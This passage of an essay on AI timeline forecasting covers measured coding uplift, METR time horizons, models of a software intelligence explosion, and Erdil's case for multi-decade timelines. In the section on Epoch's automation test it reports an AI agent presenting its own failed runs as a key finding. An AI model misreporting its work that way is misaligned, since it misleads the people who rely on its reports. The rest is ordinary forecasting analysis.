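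The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods are less independent than he said, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and each method feeds into the same model of how effective compute will grow. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before settling on his.

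### Why these dates aren't directly comparable with survey medians

The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, whereas members of the expert panel could allow for deliberate slowdowns.

In Halstead's forecast, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because the model seemed overconfident. Someone who accepts his 60% but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut it to 20% would put the overall chance at 48%. That would move her median from before January 2030 to just after it.

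The difference in milestones probably explains more of the gap than the condition does. An Automated Coder only has to write software, so a forecaster could expect one in 2028 and still expect HLMI or the panel's AGI in 2050 if she doubts that automated coding would greatly speed up everything else.

### How much faster do programmers really work?

The uplift method needs a measured speedup, and the available figures vary widely. In METR's first randomized trial, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers by 19%, a result that also appears in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The formula can't use an uplift below 1x, because there is no extra speed to double.

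A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was an underestimate, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. With that uplift and his other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030.

Staff at Anthropic reported much larger speedups. In a survey about Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the median answer was 1.25x. In another, about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the geometric mean was 4x. The speedup in excess of 1x had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3 in about seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months, partly out of respect for the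 judgment of Lifland and Greenblatt.

If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, their exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. For example, if the true extra speed was only a third of what they reported in both surveys, it still rose twelvefold, from 0.08 to 1. But if the exaggeration grew, perhaps because people were more excited about the newer model, the estimated doubling time would be too short. The trend is also uncertain because the surveys differed. The first covered 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool and reported a median, while the second reported a different kind of average.

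METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to give up AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. This is a measured gain between two models, but it covers one task and doesn't show how either compares with no AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would have made them about 2.7 times as fast, more than tripling the gain in speed.

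The highest estimates came in November. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3x to 3x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that doubling the overall pace of progress might require speeding up researchers' labor about tenfold, because computing power also limits progress. She called this estimate very uncertain, but it was close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic staff informally reported.

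That agreement is some evidence that the staff weren't wildly wrong, but it isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative and outsiders can't check the main estimate. Research labor also covers more than coding, but a tenfold uplift is still hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's August inputs, which imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5x by November. Either his starting point was too low, uplift grew far faster than he expected, or Cotra's figure is too high. Lifland and colleagues admitted that even their most aggressive model run had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report.

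### Tidy tasks and messy work

Another objection is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real jobs. They come with full instructions and a result that a program can check. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and an employee who already knew the project would often be faster. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests are used.

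In spring 2026 Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it estimated that the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that gap didn't seem to be growing quickly at the time.

Later figures from the companies suggest a bigger gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall research probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of coding activity. OpenAI gave success rates in a November follow-up. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and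 failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The 46% rate implies a 50% horizon of roughly two to four hours or a little less, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that forecasters had been badly misled. He found that benchmark scores predicted 80% horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

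Naam discusses several replies, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The second could matter a lot at 80% reliability. If a tenth of the tasks can't be done by anyone, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Other evidence points the same way as Naam's, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. And when Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

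A forecast depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. If the horizon on real work is 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months if it doubles every 3.6 months like METR's. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels, in work that began with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

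Going from 12 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030, and at one a year, in early 2040. The required horizon may well be shorter on real work, since Kokotajlo chose one year for METR's tidier tasks. Even so, four months of data from one company is too little to rule out either rate.

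## Could automated AI research compress decades into months?

Simple extrapolations assume that AI will keep improving at about its recent pace. That pace would change if AI took over AI research, and forecasters' median dates differ mainly because they disagree about how much it would change. In the November debate that Patel hosted, Erdil said this was his main disagreement with both Christiano and Kokotajlo.

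Forecasters use "intelligence explosion" for very different speeds. Erdil's example, ten years of progress in six months, is a twentyfold acceleration. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the field made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A 2025 pilot survey asked about a threefold acceleration. Someone could think a threefold acceleration likely and a twentyfold one very unlikely, so two forecasters who give different chances of an explosion may not disagree.

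### The loop and its threshold

Suppose a company has AIs that can do every part of AI research and a fixed stock of chips to run them on. Each better algorithm the AIs find lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or train better ones with the same amount of computation. The stronger workforce then finds more algorithms, and the cycle repeats. The cycle could be fast because it doesn't require building new chip factories or power stations.

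It could also slow down, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Let r, the return to research, be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. After each doubling of efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

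If r is above one, the work grows more slowly than the workforce, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer. The table shows three rounds for each case, starting from a doubling that takes 30 days.

| Round | AI researchers | Work needed (r = 2) | Time (r = 2) | Work needed (r = 0.5) | Time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 days | 1 | 30 days |
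| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 21 days | 4 | 60 days |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 15 days | 16 | 120 days |

Software becomes eight times as efficient in both cases, after 66 days in one and 210 in the other. Assuming that the first doubling takes 30 days is itself a strong assumption. Algorithms have recently tripled in efficiency each year, doubling every seven and a half months, so full automation would have to make software research seven or eight times as fast immediately.

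Over more rounds, small differences in r have enormous effects. Measured growth in effective compute was 10.7-fold a year up to 2025. At that rate, three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold gain, and ten years is about a 20-billion-fold gain.

| Return (r) | Time for three years' progress | Time for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 9 months |
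| 1 | 10 months | 34 months |
| 0.8 | 25 months | more than 150 years |

Nobody has measured r well enough to say whether it is 0.8 or 1.2. It also wouldn't stay constant, since there must be a limit to what a given chip can do, even with perfect software. If that limit is a millionfold improvement away, the loop ends after about six years' worth of progress, however fast it runs.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed public model of this process. In the model, the outcome depends mainly on the initial speedup from automation, the returns to research, and how far software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden think that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would deliver more than three years of progress in under a year, and about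 a 20% chance that they would deliver more than ten years of progress in that time.

By that standard, Erdil isn't especially skeptical. A forecaster who accepted the 20% and saw a 60% chance of full automation within three years would put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at 12%, within Erdil's range of 10–20%. Kokotajlo's figure of over 50% makes sense only if returns are much better than Davidson and Houlden expect, or if he means a milder explosion than the one Erdil described. He may mean the milder one, because he said only that progress would more likely than not accelerate "a lot".

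### Experiments need chips

AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a model with it, and a larger workforce doesn't bring more chips to train on. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research done per month = √(labor × experiment compute)

With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the labor then increases research by only 41%, and r has to be above two for progress to accelerate. The faster company in the first table would progress at a steady pace.

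One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need. If a model of a given ability takes half the computation to train, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability, which brings the threshold back towards one. This helps with ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not much with ideas whose value appears only at the scale of the company's largest models, which use as many chips as the company can spare. AIs with good research taste would also waste fewer experiments, though even perfect taste can't eliminate them all.

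The number of AI researchers may also matter less than it seems. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, and Davidson and Houlden's model accounts for the same problem among AIs working in parallel. AIs that think ten times as fast avoid some of this problem because each can still complete steps in order.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks AI's weakest abilities determine the pace of research. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said new models repeatedly amaze people, who then find within a month or so that the model has poor judgment or can't check its own work. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher anywhere near 100 times as productive.

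Suppose 70% of a research project is thinking and coding, and the other 30% is waiting for training runs or for decisions that only people can make. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project goes only 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's formula has no such ceiling because it lets extra labor make up for scarce computing power without limit, whereas extra labor can't replace the waiting in this example. In her formula, a hundredfold increase in labor gives ten times as much research.

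People who expect an explosion answer that the 30% will shrink. AIs may take over the decisions, and researchers may learn to get the same information from shorter runs. Schulman's cycle is compatible with this, since each new model catches up with people in some areas. He claimed only that there might be more rounds of the cycle than people expect, not that it would go on forever.

### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

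For over a year, Patel had argued that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now thinks that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months, and that automated research would then produce AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

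AI's rapid progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. He expects similarly rapid progress in AI research because it also consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable answers.

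Ord had objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain it. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Before it was published in 2017, several researchers had identified its central idea, attention, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, inventing it might have required only the persistence and wide knowledge of existing work that current AIs have in abundance.

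A computer can check a proof with very little computation, but checking a new training method takes a training run, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AIs will have useful ideas about AI, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they could test those ideas.

Patel answered other critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Cindy Wu had argued that finding a good measure of progress is most of the work of building AGI, because AIs learn to raise a score without gaining the ability it is meant to measure. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that real advances usually generalize.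 Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also turned out to be good at producing images.

His examples of measures are good, but they don't fully answer Wu. A company can easily check how well a model predicts text, but its customers want help with work that nobody can reliably score. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a future in which AI excels at anything people turn into a benchmark or a training exercise, but a gap persists between those exercises and reality. He thinks that future is unlikely because models already generalize from such training to some extent.

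Another reader, who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress the essay described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. His argument depends on AI becoming excellent at one narrow job, AI research, and on that research then producing AI that is good at everything else. The second step is harder to defend, because research inside a data center would have to discover the abilities AI still lacks.

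### Can AI make its own data?

In Erdil's version of the explosion, the supplies of real-world data and chips both stay roughly fixed. If better AI comes mainly from better data, a company full of brilliant AI researchers could still run short of it.

Patel paid for an experiment on this, spending tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $100,000, on computing. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the datasets had contributed more to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As Patel points out, though, the datasets had improved mainly because people got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other subject, so AIs that matched those researchers could too, which makes the result less helpful to skeptics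 than it sounds.

His finding applies less well to the later stages of training, where a model practices tasks and is scored on them. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), the forum user invertedpassion describes an industry worth about $10 billion that builds these exercises and sells them to AI companies by the thousand. To teach a model to handle a cross-border leveraged buyout, for instance, a data company hires someone who has done such deals to design the documents, the spreadsheets and the criteria for success. AI can speed this up, for example by interviewing the expert, and invertedpassion thinks a crude form of self-improvement is already under way. But the knowledge still comes from people, who supply it at human speed.

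Kokotajlo replies that AI's need for so much data is itself a flaw in its software, and that this need will "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. People learn new jobs from far fewer examples, so learning from less data must be possible. It is harder to say whether AIs could find out how within months. Human researchers have wanted more efficient learning for years, so for AIs to succeed that quickly, the researchers would have to be missing something that faster work on the same chips could reveal.

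### What forecasters said in 2025

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about these disagreements. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. Both increased spending on chips and better algorithms counted towards this growth.

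The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups doubted that growth in physical computing power would speed up much, and thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate. These forecasts are less skeptical than they look, because an explosion in 2030 would miss the deadline.

The organizers then asked how the forecasts would change if AI reached various milestones.

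| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more skeptical |

METR concluded that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The two medians do nearly meet in that scenario, but because the superforecasters changed their estimate. The experts hardly changed theirs when asked to suppose that AI outperforms people on long projects, though they thought an acceleration more likely than not if AI could replace the researchers altogether. They apparently saw a large difference between doing research projects well and doing everything a research program requires, much as Schulman does.

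Day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected AI to do better than people on them by 2027.

The groups disagreed much more about consequences. They gave probabilities for four extreme events, including world energy consumption halving or doubling in a single year and a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether this acceleration implied AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes anyway.

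The pilot is more useful for showing where informed people disagree than for its percentages. It had 18 participants, so one or two changed minds could move a median a long way, and on several questions their answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. The experts also weren't typical AI researchers, because the organizers chose them for technical research or for experience in forecasting AI, and only one had a doctorate in computer science.

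### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence on the early stages of the loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

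When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times using the figure for all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.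 Human researchers developed that method, so an acceleration in AI progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times as much research labor. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. She thinks they must arrive two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labor under her square-root formula. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to about ten. The growth rates measured up to 2025 give a slightly higher figure, because doubling the total pace at those rates requires algorithms to improve about 3.2 times as fast, which takes about ten times as much labor even before allowing for harder ideas.

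Measures of activity inside the companies have risen even faster. Patel reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. But spending and activity can grow much faster than research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had made its researchers more than twice as productive, but not eight times, because coding is only part of their job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

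Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company's survey was small and poorly framed, and that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

Mowshowitz notes that one outsider, Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2", but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The company's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling due to AI. Its filing to go public warned that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)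 found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

None of this directly measures r. People still direct the work, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". For the first year, a single jump to a faster steady pace would also look much like the start of an explosion. But Cotra argues that AI's contribution to labor must keep growing even to hold the faster pace, because the human workforce grows no faster than before and the remaining ideas are harder. If the acceleration compounds instead, her naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

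Which of these happens depends largely on bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence that a shortage of chips or data is not about to stop the loop. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part of the investigation most relevant to whether r is above one.

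## Why do some informed forecasters still expect decades?

Forecasters who give early dates usually assume that AI research will be one of the first jobs AI fully automates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) doubted this, because a researcher's job contains a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting experiments. He thought automating remote work in general was about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten, and he didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate. That made him a skeptic within the field, though economists such as William Nordhaus thought AI might need more than a century to surpass nearly everyone at nearly everything.

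### The abilities that everyone has

A month before that essay, in March 2025, Epoch AI published a debate between two of its researchers, Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Barnett thought he was probably the most bullish person at Epoch and Erdil the least. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years until the economy grew faster than 5% a year for a couple of consecutive years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was about 20 years or slightly more. Even if AI matched people at everything and needed no more computation than a brain, he was only 70–80% sure that such growth would follow.

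Erdil and Barnett both reasoned from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that the tasks people find easiest are often the hardest to automate. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years optimizing sight and movement and almost no time on algebra. Erdil's rule of thumb was that if people hardly differ in an ability, evolution has probably optimized it, and machines will take longer to match it. People differ enormously at chess, and computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in computation and software to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. People differ far less in how much food they need. Barnett's example of an optimized skill was assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do but hardly anyone does exceptionally well.

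Erdil conceded that the rule has exceptions, but it explains why AI's success in mathematics impressed him so little. Very few jobs involve proving theorems, while nearly all require people to carry out a plan, notice when it has stopped working and change it. He saw much slower progress on those skills. For example, Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of Mt Moon, an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on enough walkthroughs to tell any stuck player what to do.

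He was also struck by some puzzles from Colin Fraser, a critic of language models. In one, a model faces ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3, and pays $1 for each file it opens. Opening the first file has a 10% chance of winning $3, so it is worth only 30 cents on average. The best choice is not to play, but the models usually started opening files.

Barnett thought the main bottleneck was coherence. After a few hours of conversation, models forgot even the broad outline of what they had discussed, and most jobs depend on context that builds up over months. He thought that fixing this alone could transform the economy. Erdil agreed that the fix might be worth trillions of dollars a year but didn't think it would produce explosive growth. He also pointed out that Fraser's puzzles are short, so better memory wouldn't help with them.

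Barnett estimated a date by counting the abilities AI still lacked. AI had mastered games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the mid-2020s. If only three or four abilities remained, AI would master them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Erdil replied that the first three had taken about nine orders of magnitude of growth in computing power, which nobody can repeat soon. At three orders of magnitude per ability and the 3.6-fold annual growth measured up to 2025, each further ability would take more than five years, and three would take until about 2041 even if spending never slowed.

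Erdil also expected the list to get longer, because it always had. Models had learned to answer the common-sense questions that Yann LeCun used to pose about moving and stacking objects, but they had not transformed the economy. Even so, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade. His median was late because he saw no trend he trusted, so he fell back on a very wide range of possible difficulties.

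### Which of these abilities have appeared?

Erdil named two things that would change his mind, and both have largely happened: rapid improvement on a test of agency he could trust, and competence at games for which a model had never seen a walkthrough.

In 2025 Barnett complained that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, went round in circles on pages where the right button wasn't labelled "next". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Under the test's standard rules the score was reportedly 62.7%, which is much less impressive but still a large advance on models that wandered around Mt Moon in Pokémon.

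Coherence has also improved a lot, at least in software, where METR's 50% time horizon has reached about a working week. It is harder to find evidence that AI learns a job by doing it, as a new employee does.

Moravec's paradox holds up best for physical skill. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scored 19,000 work tasks on four signs of how hard they are to automate, including how much people's performance varies and how much data exists. Construction, maintenance and farming ranked as the least exposed to AI, and management, science and engineering as the most exposed. Management's high ranking is a problem for Erdil's argument, since managers spend much of their time making and changing plans. Either the index underrates how hard that work is to automate, or Moravec's paradox is a poor guide to agency.

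### Epoch's test on its own work

Passing a test of computer use is still different from doing a job. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to get the best available AI agents to do his own job. They failed every task he set, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders compare the output with a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six reached the employee standard on any task, though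 two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores but are 17 points apart on real work. This gap is good evidence that benchmarks leave out a lot of what employers need.

The mistakes closely resemble those Erdil described. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the answer-length limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read, which suggests it can't yet pick up a workplace's habits from examples the way a new designer would. In November, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

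A score of 82% doesn't mean AI can do 82% of the job. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern helps explain why models that do most things well have had only a modest effect on the economy. It also suggests that the effect could grow abruptly. The right-hand column stays near zero until the last few points of improvement in the left-hand one, so someone who had watched it for years would be badly surprised by the rise.

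Epoch's headline result also partly follows from how it runs the test. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always show AI falling short.

The Remote Labor Index gives a second measure, with a fixed standard. Judges compare each AI's work on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. When the index began, the best AI did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the share at about 16%. The ratio of successes to failures has therefore risen about sevenfold, and another sevenfold rise would take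 the share to nearly 60%.

### Revenue, chips and physical work

Erdil based his date mostly on revenue. He distrusted extrapolating from how clever AI seems, since nobody knows how clever it must be to do every remote job. Revenue at least has a natural target, the total earnings of people who could work from home. They earn about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, by his rough estimate, about $20 trillion worldwide. He asked when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would earn that much.

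Nvidia was earning roughly $160 billion a year in early 2025, seven doublings short of the target. If the first doubling takes a year, the date depends almost entirely on the growth rate after that.

| Growth rate | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 7 years |
| Falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| Halves with each doubling, so that revenue rises in a straight line | 127 years |

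Erdil thought the middle row most plausible because fast-growing industries nearly always slow down. He gave the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. The 30% was a guess, but he argued that almost any slowdown would push the date decades away.

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Erdil had underestimated revenue growth before, which he called his most informative mistake. In 2023 he thought the leading companies might take ten years to reach $30–100 billion in annual revenue, but by March 2025 he expected them to reach it in 2028 or 2029. Two more years of fast growth don't refute his forecast, though, because a slowdown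 in the 2030s would still produce a late date.

His second argument was about the number of chips. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research an AI agent does online. If this advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get more human, AI will need at least as much computation as the brains it replaces. The world's eight billion brains, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform about 8 × 10^24 operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, which is 2,000 times less.

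That gap is smaller than it sounds. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate it would match all human brains by late 2032. Its capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and on communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold, fast enough to close the gap by the end of 2029. Erdil also counted every brain, including those of infants and farmers, although his argument concerned people who do remote work. If one person in ten does such work, the 2032 date comes more than two years earlier. By October 2026, Epoch expected the chips under construction to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

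The high cost of AI's newest abilities may not last either. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of doing whole jobs falls as fast as it has for the mathematics, science and games that Epoch measured, an AI worker that at first cost ten times as much as a person would be cheaper than the person within a year.

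Physical work is a harder limit to overcome. By Erdil's figures, jobs that people can do remotely account for 46% of American wages. Suppose the economy needs remote and on-site work in fixed proportions, AI does all the remote work for free, and everyone it displaces retrains for on-site work. The on-site workforce grows from 54 units of labor to 100, so output can rise by at most 85%. Spread over ten years, that adds about six percentage points to annual growth, and over thirty years about two. Then the boost ends, unless robots take over the on-site work. In practice, firms could substitute some remote work for on-site work, so the true limit is higher. But the example shows how a forecaster could expect AI to do every remote job without expecting 30% annual growth.

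For this reason Erdil expected AI to change the world through a broad economic loop. GATE, Epoch's economic simulation, models such a loop, in which investment buys computing power, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The loop depends on mines, factories and power stations, and it speeds up only after AI has automated a good deal of the economy. Erdil doubted the faster, software-only loop, and in April 2025 gave only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would be ten times faster for even a few months in the following decade.

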